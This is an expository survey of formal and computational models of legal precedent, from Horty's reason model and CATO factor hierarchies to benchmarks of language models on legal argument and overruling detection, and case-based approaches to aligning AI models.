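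Under Horty's 2017 model, the second court was free to decide as it did, even though 18 months is more than a year. A reason based on a dimension sets a minimum or maximum, such as "at least 12 months" or "at most 24 months", and a court that decides a case ranks the winner's reason above every reason that the loser had. In the first case the absence was 36 months, so the loser had "at most 36 months" and looser reasons such as "at most 40 months", but not "at most 24 months". The first court therefore did not rank "at most 24 months" below the winner's reason, and the second court could rely on it. The second court could not have relied on "at most 40 months", because the first court had ranked that reason below the winner's.

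The same thing happens with any absence shorter than 36 months, even by a day. The side that lost the precedent can cite the exact length of the new absence, which no earlier court has weighed. The precedent then binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the winner on every dimension, which is the result model. The first court's one-year standard no longer has any effect.

Plain factors do not cause this collapse. The invented bakery, which guarded its recipe but disclosed it in supply talks, had a weaker case than the adhesives company in case A because it had no signed agreement. But the missing agreement did not give the supermarket a factor of its own. On a scale, by contrast, anything that weakens one side's case strengthens the other's.

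Horty later changed his definition in *Modifying the reason model* (2020) so that the two models differ even when cases have dimensions. Rigoni had already proposed another solution in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent* (2018). He treats a dimension as a series of factors with a switching point, the value at which it stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. The first domicile decision puts the switching point at 12 months or less, so 18 months favours a change. The second court was therefore wrong to say otherwise.

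Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that Rigoni treats the stated standard of one year as the ratio, while the 2017 model treats it as a non-binding passing remark. Rigoni's reading fits the purpose of the reason model better, but it gives a court a lot of power. A judge with only a 36-month absence before her could state a standard of a year, or a week, and so settle every longer absence without having seen such a case.

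Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a middle position in which the facts of a precedent settle some cases and its stated reason only creates a presumption about others. The first decision settles that an absence of 36 months or more changes the domicile, and creates a presumption that an absence between 12 and 36 months does too. The second decision settles that an absence of up to 18 months does not change the domicile. An absence between 18 and 24 months then presumptively does not change it, and one between 24 and 36 months presumptively does.

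Bench-Capon and Atkinson have also argued that dimensions do not belong in the reasons at all, calling their inclusion an unnecessary complication. In the version they develop in *Precedential Constraint* (2021), a court first uses the dimensions to decide which factors are present, and then compares cases by factors alone. Once "long stay" covers every absence of at least 12 months, a court can't use the difference between 18 and 36 months to distinguish two cases.

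Some precedents matter only at the first stage. In *Emery v. Marcan*, the court accepted that a plaintiff could occasionally show parts drawings to a limited number of outsiders without necessarily destroying their secrecy. The pump maker in case B, who told two workshops, could cite *Emery* to argue that factor F10 (disclosure to outsiders) was not present. Bench-Capon and Atkinson call decisions like this ascription precedents, which fix the range of a factor but establish no preference between the parties.

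This simplifies the comparison of cases, but the dispute about the 18 months recurs at the first stage. Bench-Capon and Atkinson allow a court to set the range of "long stay" by the result model, the reason model or Rigoni's switching points, and these give different answers.

The second stage also needs some information about degree. Suppose a plaintiff with a unique product lost because it had disclosed its secret to outsiders (F10), and a later plaintiff with a unique product disclosed its secret in a public forum (F27). The later plaintiff's case is worse, but the precedent doesn't apply to it because its factors don't include F10. The proposed remedy is to record the weaker factor as well whenever the stronger one is present.

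A single threshold on each dimension is not always enough. The court in a domicile case may also consider how much of the taxpayer's income comes from abroad, and accept a shorter absence if the share is larger. Suppose it finds a change of domicile for someone who was away for 14 months and earned 95 per cent abroad, and for someone who was away for 28 months and earned 35 per cent abroad. If the law required only a minimum absence and a minimum share, those minimums could be no higher than 14 months and 35 per cent. A person with exactly 14 months and 35 per cent would then qualify too, despite earning a smaller share abroad than the first person and being away for less time than the second.

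Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, therefore draw a line through a graph of the two dimensions. In their illustration, nobody changes domicile in under 12 months. After that, the share of income the taxpayer may still earn at home rises steeply until 18 months, then more slowly until it reaches a ceiling of 75 per cent at 30 months. The *Data General* case in HYPO, where promises of secrecy made up for 6,000 disclosures, suggests a similar trade-off.

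A precedent settles every case that is at least as strong on both dimensions. Between the precedents, the line separating the two outcomes could take many shapes, and its slope depends on how the judge weighs stability against taxing people where they work. Dimensions can therefore be converted into factors, but sometimes only two at a time, and the precedents leave much of the conversion to the judge.

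### Issues

Suppose one plaintiff won because its security measures (F6) outweighed the ease of reverse engineering (F16). Another won because outsiders' promises of secrecy (F12) outweighed the disclosure to them (F10). If a third case has all four factors, the reason model leaves the court free to decide for either side, because the court can distinguish the first precedent by F10 and the second by F16. Yet it seems that the third plaintiff should win, since courts have already found each of its weaknesses outweighed.

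Bench-Capon and Atkinson trace the problem to treating a case as one undivided bundle of factors. They apply the reason model separately to each of IBP's issues, and then combine the results by ordinary logic. They illustrate this with six real cases, which they put in an order of their own. Three of the cases set these priorities:

| Issue | Priority | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the information | Unique product (F15) over reverse engineering possible (F16) | *K & G v. G & G* |
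| Improper means | Restricted materials used (F14) over actual reverse engineering (F25) | *K & G v. G & G* |
| Secrecy | Outsiders promised secrecy (F12) over disclosure to outsiders (F10) | *Televation v. Saindon* |
| Confidential relationship | Defendant knew of confidentiality (F21) over disclosure in negotiations (F1) | *National Instruments v. Hycel* |

The tavern owner's claim against Jack Daniel's then follows from the first and last rows, and Boeing's claim from the last two. When Bench-Capon and Atkinson compared whole cases instead, the precedents settled neither claim. The tavern owner had disclosed his recipe in negotiations, which distinguished *K & G*, and reverse engineering was possible, which distinguished *National Instruments*.

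Judges seem to cite precedents this way. On whether the cocktail recipe could be a trade secret, the court cited two decisions only to show that courts had protected information that competitors could easily duplicate, and did not compare the other facts. Bench-Capon and Atkinson also point out that IBP reached a prediction far more often than a program that compared whole cases. That supports the claim that precedents settle more cases when they are applied to issues, though predicting a decision does not show that precedent required it.

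Whole-case comparison can also bind a court that should be free. Under the reason model the bakery had to win, because the court in A had ranked security measures (F6) above disclosure in negotiations (F1). In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's scheme these factors belong to different issues. F6 shows that the plaintiff kept its secret, while F1 counts against a confidential relationship. The bakery must show that the supermarket either owed it a duty or used improper means, and it has no factor for either, so it loses. In A the signed agreement (F4) was the factor that countered F1, so a court that gave only security measures as its reason had not addressed the disputed issue of a confidential relationship.

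The change also affects the undecided case N. The lock maker wins on secrecy and, by *National Instruments*, on the confidential relationship. But it must also win on the mechanism's value, and the only factor on that issue, reverse engineering (F16), favours the manufacturer. The lock maker's best distinction from B is that the manufacturer knew the mechanism was confidential, but this no longer helps because it bears on a different issue.

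This result depends on where the boundaries between issues lie. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that the court in the tavern owner's case seems to have treated his security measures as outweighing reverse engineering, although their scheme puts security measures under secrecy. They suggest either counting security measures towards value as well, or merging value and secrecy into the single issue of whether there was a trade secret. With either change, the lock maker wins N if the tavern owner's case is a precedent. If B is the only precedent on that issue, the manufacturer still wins, because the court in B ranked F16 above F6.

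Separating knowledge from reverse engineering is also open to a legal objection. *Goldberg v. Medtronic* upheld a duty of confidence although the information was available elsewhere, and so connects two issues that the scheme keeps apart.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson accept that precedents would settle more cases if the issues were finer, and they propose experiments to find which level of detail predicts best. The law itself is a better source for the boundaries between issues. In trade secret law, they come from the Restatement of Torts. In other areas, they may come from a statute or from what Rigoni calls a framework precedent, a decision that matters for the test it lays down. His example is *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), where the Supreme Court set out a three-part test for whether state money for religious schools violates the constitutional ban on establishing a religion.

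### Hierarchies

Judges often reason from facts to issues through intermediate concepts, such as notice of confidentiality in CATO's factor hierarchy. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), Canavotto and Horty argue that decisions about these concepts should also bind later courts. In their example, two parents, Jo and Jack, decide whether a child can have ice cream.

Emma folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but threw her toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Jo decides in steps whether Emma should get ice cream. Because Emma folded her clothes, Jo concludes that she tidied her room and therefore behaved at home. Jo also concludes that Emma misbehaved at school, because she was inattentive. Jo considers behaving at home more important, so Emma gets ice cream.

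Max, who made his bed and interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack. Max has no basic fact in common with Emma, but making his bed means he behaved at home, and interrupting his teacher means he misbehaved at school. Jo has already ranked behaving at home above misbehaving at school, so Jack must give Max ice cream. If Jo's decision is reduced to its basic facts, it establishes only that folding clothes outranks throwing toys and being inattentive, which has no bearing on Max.

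Reducing a decision to its basic facts can also create an unintended constraint. For example, a child folded her clothes, handed in her homework and was inattentive. Jo finds that she behaved at home, and that she also behaved at school because of the homework, so nothing weighs against the ice cream. In the reduced version, folding clothes outranks being inattentive. A later child who folded his clothes and was inattentive, but handed in no homework, would then have to get ice cream, although Jo never compared good behaviour at home with bad behaviour at school.

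The same structure can settle a point in N. Suppose the court in A reasoned that the buyer had notice of confidentiality because it signed an agreement, and that notice outweighed the disclosure in negotiations. Nobody signed anything in N, but the manufacturer's knowledge (F21) also shows notice, and no factor in N counts against it. The court in N must then find a confidential relationship. In CATO, the lock maker could use this comparison only to argue that the missing signature matters less, and the manufacturer could answer that argument. The hierarchy makes the comparison binding, provided the court in A relied on notice and not on the express agreement.

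Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors "do not form part of the law", whereas judges have to resolve the issues, which appear in statutes and leading decisions. CATO's developers drew up its hierarchy to describe how judges had reasoned, and no judge has to accept it. Canavotto and Horty do not dispute this for trade secrets. They reply that they want to understand reasoning from norms in general, including in the ethics of AI, and that Max's case shows what is lost without intermediate factors.

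The two positions are more similar than they appear. Jo stated her intermediate findings herself. If the opinion in A includes a finding of notice, that finding is part of the court's reasoning and can reasonably be treated as binding. But if an analyst supplied the finding from a chart, treating it as binding would require a later judge to follow the analyst rather than the court.

Hierarchies also need a way to leave points undecided. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, 2025) illustrates this with an example about bail. A risk of reoffending counts against bail, while strong ties to the community and a record of turning up for trial count in its favour. The risk of reoffending in turn depends on matters such as a criminal record and schooling. A judge may refuse bail because the defendant has no ties and has missed earlier trials, without assessing the risk of reoffending. A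 model that marked that risk as absent would record a finding the judge never made.

Van Woerkom extends the result model to such incomplete cases and to hierarchies, then combines hierarchies with dimensions. The risk can then be a score from 1 to 10 that affects the decision on bail. Because he starts from the result model, precedents in his versions constrain later decisions only a fortiori.

### Conflicting precedents

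The reason model permits a decision that keeps the case base consistent. If two decisions already contradict each other, no further decision can pass that test. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example from trade secrets in which, in every case, reverse engineering is possible (F16) and the plaintiff has taken security measures (F6).

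| Case | Other factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plaintiff told outsiders (F10) | Plaintiff |
| 2 | Defendant deceived the plaintiff (F26) | Defendant |
| 3 | Both | Undecided |

The plaintiff in case 2 lost despite having a stronger claim than the plaintiff in case 1, who won. Under the result model, case 3 must go to the plaintiff because of case 1 and to the defendant because of case 2.

Horty has outlined a notion of constraint that also covers inconsistent case bases, and Ilaria Canavotto took up the problem in 2022. A natural test is whether a new decision adds a contradiction that the precedents did not already contain. Under this test the court may decide case 3 either way, because following either precedent would set only priorities that the precedent already set.

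The conflict does not affect every other case. Suppose a fourth plaintiff took security measures, was deceived and told outsiders, but nobody could reverse-engineer the product. A decision for the defendant would have to rank F10 above F6, contrary to case 1. Case 2 does not support that ranking, because its defendant won on reverse engineering, so the plaintiff must win. The drawback of this test is that it treats the two conflicting decisions as equals, while a real judge would ask which court made them and when.

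Di Florio and colleagues build those questions into a modal logic, a logic with operators for what holds in other situations, here in later cases or cases from higher courts. Their rules follow the civil courts of England and Wales in simplified form. A higher court binds a lower one, and the Supreme Court may overrule itself, while the Court of Appeal and the High Court must follow their own decisions. A decision is *per incuriam* (Latin for "through lack of care") if the court went against a binding precedent without the power to do so. In their running example, the High Court has to decide a new case, and six earlier decisions are relevant to it:

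| Decision, oldest first | Court | Winner | Effect on the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | Plaintiff | None, because decision 3 overruled it |
| 2 | A court below the Supreme Court | Plaintiff | Binding |
| 3 | Supreme Court | Defendant | Binding |
| 4 | High Court | Plaintiff | None, because it went against decision 3 |
| 5 | County court | Defendant | None, because county courts bind nobody |
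| 6 | County court | Plaintiff | None, for the same reason |

Decisions 2 and 3 still conflict. The logic then applies a principle that American courts also use, that the latest decision of the highest court prevails. The defendant therefore wins. A recent decision of a lower court can't displace an older one from a higher court. If the two best precedents come from equally high courts at effectively the same time, the conflict remains and the logic returns both outcomes.

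Much of the work is in determining which decisions are no longer binding, because the exceptions interact. An overruling has no effect if the overruling court ignored a binding precedent, and a court does not act *per incuriam* by ignoring a decision that another court had already overruled. A program would therefore have to trace the whole chain of earlier decisions. Someone would also have to specify which decisions are relevant to which, since the logic works with any notion of relevance. Di Florio and colleagues proved that their axioms are sound and complete for their models, and they propose the logic as a basis for software that checks legal predictions. They have not tested it on real case law.

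*Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) handles conflicts between precedents with a defeasible deontic logic, in which rules about obligations and permissions can defeat one another. Each precedent contains its own small set of rules, so it can record why someone owed something as well as who won. For example, a rule might permit a defendant not to pay if the contract is void and he acted in good faith. A precedent's ratio is a minimal chain of reasoning that leads to its outcome. New cases are decided using the most similar precedents. If these conflict, the ones with priority prevail, for instance because a higher court decided them. If priority does not resolve the conflict, the case stays undecided.

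This handles contradictions sensibly, but the measure of similarity is crude. It counts the factors on which two cases agree, including those that both lack, regardless of which side they favor. On the six factors of the lock dispute, N agrees with B on four and with A on three, so B is the closest precedent and the manufacturer wins on similarity alone. HYPO's ranking had the same weakness.

### Checking real decisions for consistency

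The same a fortiori test can check a large set of past decisions for consistency. Suppose a tool rates a defendant with two earlier convictions as high risk, and a younger defendant with four as low risk. If youth and earlier convictions both raise the risk, the ratings contradict each other. Van Woerkom ran such checks with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. One of his datasets contains scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He also analysed the CORELS dataset and two others, on tort and welfare.

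We cannot tell from a contradiction alone which of the two ratings was wrong, or whether either was. The younger defendant may differ in a way the dataset omits, just as a court may distinguish a precedent on a fact that nobody had listed as a factor. Van Woerkom also examines binning, or sorting values into a few groups, which can produce contradictions by itself. If the data record only "one to three convictions", defendants with one and three convictions look identical, and a tool that sensibly rates them differently will seem to contradict itself.

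Passing the test can also mean little. A tool that adds up weighted values and compares the total with a cut-off will always pass if every weight points in the assumed direction, because a case that is stronger on every dimension gets a higher total. The weights could still be badly wrong, and a tool that rated every defendant as high risk would also pass.

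## Language models that find factors and argue from cases

All the methods so far, including checking decisions for consistency, start from cases that someone has already described. HYPO, CATO and the reason model could use factor F21 (the manufacturer knew the mechanism was confidential) in the lock dispute, but none of them could have found it in the manufacturer's internal messages. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can read the messages. It can also write the kind of arguments that HYPO put together from stored parts. Much of the research on how well models do these tasks comes from Ashley's group in Pittsburgh, which usually tests them on CATO's 26 factors.

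### Finding the factors

Factor ascription is the step from a description of the facts to a list of factors. *Factors, Issues and Values* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2015) describes it as the second of three stages. A court establishes the facts from the evidence, decides which factors those facts amount to, and then weighs the factors. Most programs covered only the last stage, because their builders studied appeals, where the lower court has usually settled the facts.

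SMILE was the early attempt to automate the middle stage, and its mistakes lowered IBP's accuracy by about 20 points. Santosh and colleagues expect that language models will make building models of a legal field much less work.

The University of Pittsburgh School of Law lists a series of papers by Morgan Gray, Jaromir Savelka, Wesley Oliver and Ashley that follow this change. The series began with reasonable suspicion, the standard American police must meet to briefly detain someone. A 2020 paper dealt with the factors of suspicion, papers in 2022 and 2023 dealt with identifying relevant factors automatically, and another 2023 paper examined whether OpenAI's GPT models could relieve people of annotating cases.

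Drawing up a list of factors is a bigger task than finding listed factors in a text. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) had language models produce factors and their definitions from court opinions, with a little human help. These factors predicted case outcomes moderately well, though not as well as factors defined by experts.

That could be good enough for exploring a field that no expert has analysed. But predicting outcomes is a weak test of whether a list contains a court's reasons, because a feature can correlate with winning without being a reason any judge would accept. The choice of factors can also determine who must win, as it did for the bakery.

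Language models may also learn the experts' factors without being given a list. Zhang and Ashley looked for signs of this in a 2026 study of three small open models (two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and one of Google's Gemma 2). A model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations. For each factor, Zhang and Ashley trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict whether the factor is present.

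The test material was about 7,900 passages of two to four sentences. One language model wrote them, a second labelled them and a third settled disagreements. A human check confirmed the labels on 217 of 220 passages. The probes scored between 0.998 and 1 on passages not used to train them. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that a probe ranks every passage with the factor above every passage without it.

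A classifier that only counted words and word pairs, without a language model, was also nearly perfect. The sample passages suggest that repeated wording explains this. Three of the four that illustrate missing security measures (F19) contain the phrase "a shared drive with no access controls". The probes may therefore have learned to detect the wording rather than the legal idea. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages that keep the words but change the legal facts, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

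They also broke the activations down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The best single feature for each factor scored about 0.95 on average, compared with less than 0.6 for five features picked at random. But in the smallest model, the same feature was the best for both information that could be learned by reverse engineering (F16) and information that the defendant did reverse-engineer (F25). In the lock dispute only F16 is present, because the manufacturer never took a lock apart, so a tool that relied on this feature alone could easily add F25, which hurts the lock maker.

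Nobody has yet tested whether the models use these signals. Researchers would have to suppress or amplify a feature and check whether the model's answers change. Zhang and Ashley leave that test to later work. Real case files are harder than these passages because several factors occur together and the parties dispute the facts.

### Three-step arguments

If a person supplies the factors, a language model can write HYPO's three-step argument. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, calls programs with hand-built legal knowledge "passé" but thinks argument schemes may still be useful as instructions. A prompt can give the three steps as a template for the model to fill in with the cases' factors. According to Ashley, suitable prompts can also get models to identify how strongly a factor is present, which would restore some of the information lost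 when CATO dropped HYPO's scales.

*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) measures how far such arguments can be trusted, including whether they contain invented factors or leave factors unused. An argument about N would contain an invented factor if it claimed that the manufacturer, like the buyer in case A, had signed an agreement. An argument for the lock maker would leave a factor unused if it never mentioned the manufacturer's knowledge.

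They ran three tests, each on 30 sets of invented cases. Each set contained a new case and two precedents, and each case had about 12 factors. In the first test, the model had to write a normal three-step argument. In the second, they reversed the order of the precedents, so the model had to work out from the outcomes which one helped which side. In the third, the new case shared no factor with either precedent, and they prompted the model to say so in a set phrase and stop.

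The table gives the results for the first and third tests. The rates are percentages of all the factors in the three cases.

| Model | Invented factors, test 1 | Factors used, test 1 | Correct refusals out of 30, test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 85% | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.1% | 42% | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.6% | 78% | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6% | 65% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.0% | 54% | 15 |
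| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6% | 69% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 8.6% | 73% | 7 |
| QwQ 32B | 8.3% | 61% | 17 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as highly accurate at avoiding invented factors. This description fits GPT-4o, which on these figures made about one such mistake in every eight arguments. But a set has about 36 factors, so a rate of 8.6 per cent means about three false statements in each argument. The two models with the highest rates, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and QwQ, were the two optimised for reasoning. In a manual review, Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed a factor to the wrong case, though omissions were more common. GPT-4o, for example, claimed that a factor from the new case was also in the precedent.

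Leaving out a factor isn't always a mistake, because a lawyer has no reason to mention a fact that only helps the opponent. But some of the omitted factors would have helped the side being argued. In one argument for the plaintiff, Llama 3 8B didn't mention that in both cases a former employee had brought the plaintiff's tools to the defendant.

All these figures also depend on another language model, GPT-4.1, which read each argument and listed the factors cited in it. Zhang and colleagues spot-checked these lists and found them highly accurate.

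The models were much worse at refusing. Three of the eight never refused, and only GPT-4o refused reliably. DeepSeek-R1-Distill wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had nothing in common, then claimed that they shared two factors and continued. HYPO could not make this mistake, because it has no precedent to cite when it finds no shared dimensions.

The test is a fair way to check whether models follow an instruction, but it is a poor measure of legal judgement. In the published example, the new plaintiff took security measures and was the victim of invasive techniques, and no factor favours the defendant. The plaintiff in the first precedent had no factor in its favour and had disclosed its secret both in negotiations and in a public forum, yet it won. A real court is unlikely to have ruled that way. But if one had, the new plaintiff should win a fortiori, because its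 case is stronger, even though the two cases share no factors.

Later work has tried to reduce these errors. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) proposes having several language-model agents reflect on an argument to reduce invented facts, unused facts and failures to refuse. Outside trade secret law, *ArgAssist* (2026) describes a system that writes arguments for both sides of an insurance dispute. Adding relevant statutes and earlier cases consistently brought its arguments closer to those the parties had made in court.

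An argument that cites the right precedent may not show how the model reached its conclusion. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) warns against treating a model's legal citations as sufficient evidence that its stated reasoning is faithful.

### Which differences matter

A list of differences between two cases is of little use to a lawyer who doesn't know which ones the opponent can explain away. CATO's factor hierarchy was built for this, and Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned it into a test with definite answers. They use the word "concern" for CATO's abstract factors and define the moves as follows:

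- A factor effectively supports a concern or issue above it in the hierarchy if every link between them is strong. If any link is weak, the support still counts, unless the same case has an opposing factor with a strong path to the same point.
- A distinction can be emphasised if, at some point above it, the other case has no effective support for the same side.
- A distinction can be downplayed if, at some point above it, another factor gives the other case that support.
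- A distinction is significant if it can be emphasised and cannot be downplayed.

A conventional program applies these rules to invented pairs of cases, and the language models have to reproduce its answers in three tasks. Suppose that a model has to compare N with precedent A:

1. The model lists every distinction. Here these are the signed agreement (F4), which only A has, and the ease of reverse engineering (F16), which only N has.
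2. The model decides whether one given distinction can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed. For the signed agreement, both answers are yes. N has no other sign of an express agreement, but the manufacturer's knowledge also shows notice of confidentiality.
3. The model lists all the significant distinctions. On the links from CATO's hierarchy shown earlier, only reverse engineering qualifies.

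Each task had 253 pairs, with four factors in each case. The prompts gave the factors as labels marked with the side they favour, the rules, one solved example and, for the second and third tasks, the hierarchy written out as a diagram. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the program's answer exactly. Five of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The sixth was a version of Qwen3 that answers directly.

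| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3, direct answers | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

The perfect scores on the first task are unsurprising, because the labels already give the side each factor favours and the only remaining step is to compare two short lists.

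Accuracy fell sharply on the third task partly because scoring was by exact match, so one wrong judgement made a whole list wrong. GPT-5 judged single distinctions correctly 92 per cent of the time. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions between them, and eight independent judgements at that rate would all be right about 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 got only 23 per cent of the lists right, so exact matching does not explain the whole drop. The pairs in the third task may have been harder, or the models may make more mistakes when they repeat the procedure for several distinctions.

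The second task's scores are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues define the correct answer as a pair of judgements, one about emphasising and one about downplaying, but in their published prompt they ask for a single verdict on whether the distinction is significant. If they scored that verdict alone, a model could get about half right by guessing, and the direct-answer version of Qwen3 did worse than that.

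The definition of significance is the most doubtful part. At any point above a distinction, the other case either has effective support for the same side or lacks it. A distinction that cannot be downplayed anywhere can therefore always be emphasised, so the condition about emphasising is redundant. A distinction is significant only if the other case has nothing comparable at any level, even the most general. By this standard, the missing signature in N is insignificant because the manufacturer's knowledge makes up for it at one of several points, although in CATO the manufacturer could still emphasise it at the others.

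In one of the study's examples, the plaintiff in the precedent had disclosed its information in a public forum (F27), and the plaintiff in the new case had disclosed its information in negotiations (F1). Both factors count against the plaintiff's efforts to keep the secret, so the official answer is that the public disclosure is not a significant distinction. Most lawyers would say that telling everyone is very different from telling one possible business partner, but a model that gave that answer would be marked wrong.

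The test does show whether a model can apply a fixed procedure to a diagram, and some of the errors were unambiguous. For example, gpt-oss-120b called identical products a significant distinction because it overlooked a path through the hierarchy from another factor.

Zhang and colleagues argue that such weaknesses may also exist in ordinary legal work, where adapting analyses that models have seen before can hide them. Alternatively, a model could reason well about locks and contracts but poorly about numbered labels. Comparing how models perform on the same cases written as labels and as stories would help to separate these explanations.

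Models also wrote more when they were wrong. GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (pieces of text) for wrong answers in the second task and 3,081 for correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, using slightly fewer tokens for its wrong answers in both harder tasks. Hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes, so the pattern does not show that thinking longer makes answers worse. The reasoning version of Qwen3 used the most tokens of any model and did best on the third task.

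All six models date from the middle of 2025, and nobody seems to have published results on these tasks for later models. The gap between the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that training in long reasoning makes a large difference, so the newest models may do much better. Repeating the test should be easy, because a program generates both the cases and the answers.

### Precedents that are no longer good law

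A well-argued analogy fails if a later court has overruled the precedent. Di Florio and colleagues' logic can determine which decisions still bind, but a program that reads real opinions must first recognise when one decision overrules another. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, included a simple version of this task, in which the model decides whether a short excerpt overrules an earlier case.

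Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested models on whole opinions. Their 236 examples come from an official list of decisions that the United States Supreme Court has expressly overruled. The models received the overruling opinion, typically about 17,600 words long, and had to answer three kinds of question. In the first, they had to name the overruled case or cases. In the second, they were given the names of both cases and had to say whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The third reversed the two cases, so that the overruling described was impossible. The models could answer the second and third kinds with true, false or unknown.

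| Model | Names every overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled cases in 173 of the 236 examples. When it was given the answer and asked to confirm it, it confirmed the overruling in only 100 and answered "unknown" in 131. GPT-5 rarely answered "unknown" but wrongly denied the overruling in 55 examples.

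Zhang and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the last two columns that the models rely on shallow logic, such as the order of the dates, and lack a deeper understanding of the opinions. The design can't quite establish that, because the correct answer was always "true" for the second question and always "false" for the third. A model that answered "false" to everything would score 0 per cent on the second and 100 per cent on the third. A better test would also ask about cases that the opinion cites or distinguishes without overruling them. The models' errors on the first question included confusing such cases.

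The models also did worse on older examples. GPT-5 named the overruled cases in 82 per cent of the examples from 1954 onwards but only 35 per cent of those from before 1882, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 75 to 65 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to older legal language and to training texts that are mostly modern. The models may also remember well-known modern overrulings from their training, which would raise the recent scores even if they didn't read the opinion. The oldest group contains 17 examples, so its percentages are rough.

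The models sometimes named a case that the opinion never mentions. When asked about a 1914 decision, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named one from 1925, an error a lawyer would spot from the dates. GPT-5's wrong denials are more dangerous, because each would leave an overruled decision in the case base, where it could be cited in later arguments.

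## Steering language models with decided cases

Alignment researchers have also used the idea of precedent to control how language models behave. In case-based alignment, developers guide a model with decided cases, either instead of written principles or alongside them. A case is typically a request that a user might make, and the decision is a judgement about how the model should respond.

The usual alternative starts from principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model compares possible answers by these principles, and the developers use the comparisons to train a model to give better answers. Anyone can read the list, and the developers can easily change it. But its general terms have the same open texture as "vehicle" in Hart's park rule, and a list may not specify how its principles combine.

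Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this second problem in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They used the same list of principles to choose between pairs of answers in two ways, with a language model as judge and by majority vote. The two methods agreed only 73 per cent of the time, while random choices would agree about half the time.

### Building a repository of cases

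In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting judged cases to supplement the principles. They pointed out that medicine, business and law all teach through case studies, because general principles do not convey how the circumstances of a situation interact. Communities hold different values, but people who cannot agree on a principle may still agree on what a model should do in a particular case. A repository is also separate from any one model, so a developer can reuse it with the next model.

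Their procedure has four steps, which they illustrated with requests for legal advice:

1. Collect seed cases. The team gathered 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help.
2. Ask experts what matters. In August 2023, 20 legal experts from the United States and Britain met online in six small groups. They discussed which of five responses would be appropriate: a warning that the question may break the rules, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with legal facts, or a follow-up question. The facts that affected their choices became the key dimensions.
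3. Generate variants. GPT-4 rewrites a seed case several times, changing the details along one dimension.
4. Ask the public. Crowd workers rate how appropriate each response is and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. They can also correct the generated cases.

One seed case came from the owner of a mobile game company who wanted a legal strategy. The company had millions of American players, ran advertisements and sold user data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether some players were children and whether the advertisers collected data too. GPT-4 turned the second question into three cases, in which the advertisers collected no data, collected it for themselves, or collected it and shared it with the company.

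HYPO made its hypotheticals in much the same way, but its dimensions recorded which direction helped the plaintiff, and these dimensions record no direction. If children are among the players, that could be a reason to refuse, because a mistake would do more harm, or to give specific facts, because a children's privacy law may apply. With five possible responses and no recorded direction, a program cannot tell when a new case follows from an old one a fortiori.

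Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgements. According to Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026, first written in 2024), they had not yet used the approach to train a model.

### Case law grounding

Two members of the team tested a simpler method that needs no expert workshops. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, decide a new case in three steps:

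1. A program converts the text of each case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and retrieves the past cases closest to the new one.
2. A person or a language model sorts the retrieved cases. A case is a "precedent" if it supports deciding the new case in a similar way, and "doesn't apply" if some critical difference defeats the comparison.
3. The program derives the decision from the past decisions in the selected precedents.

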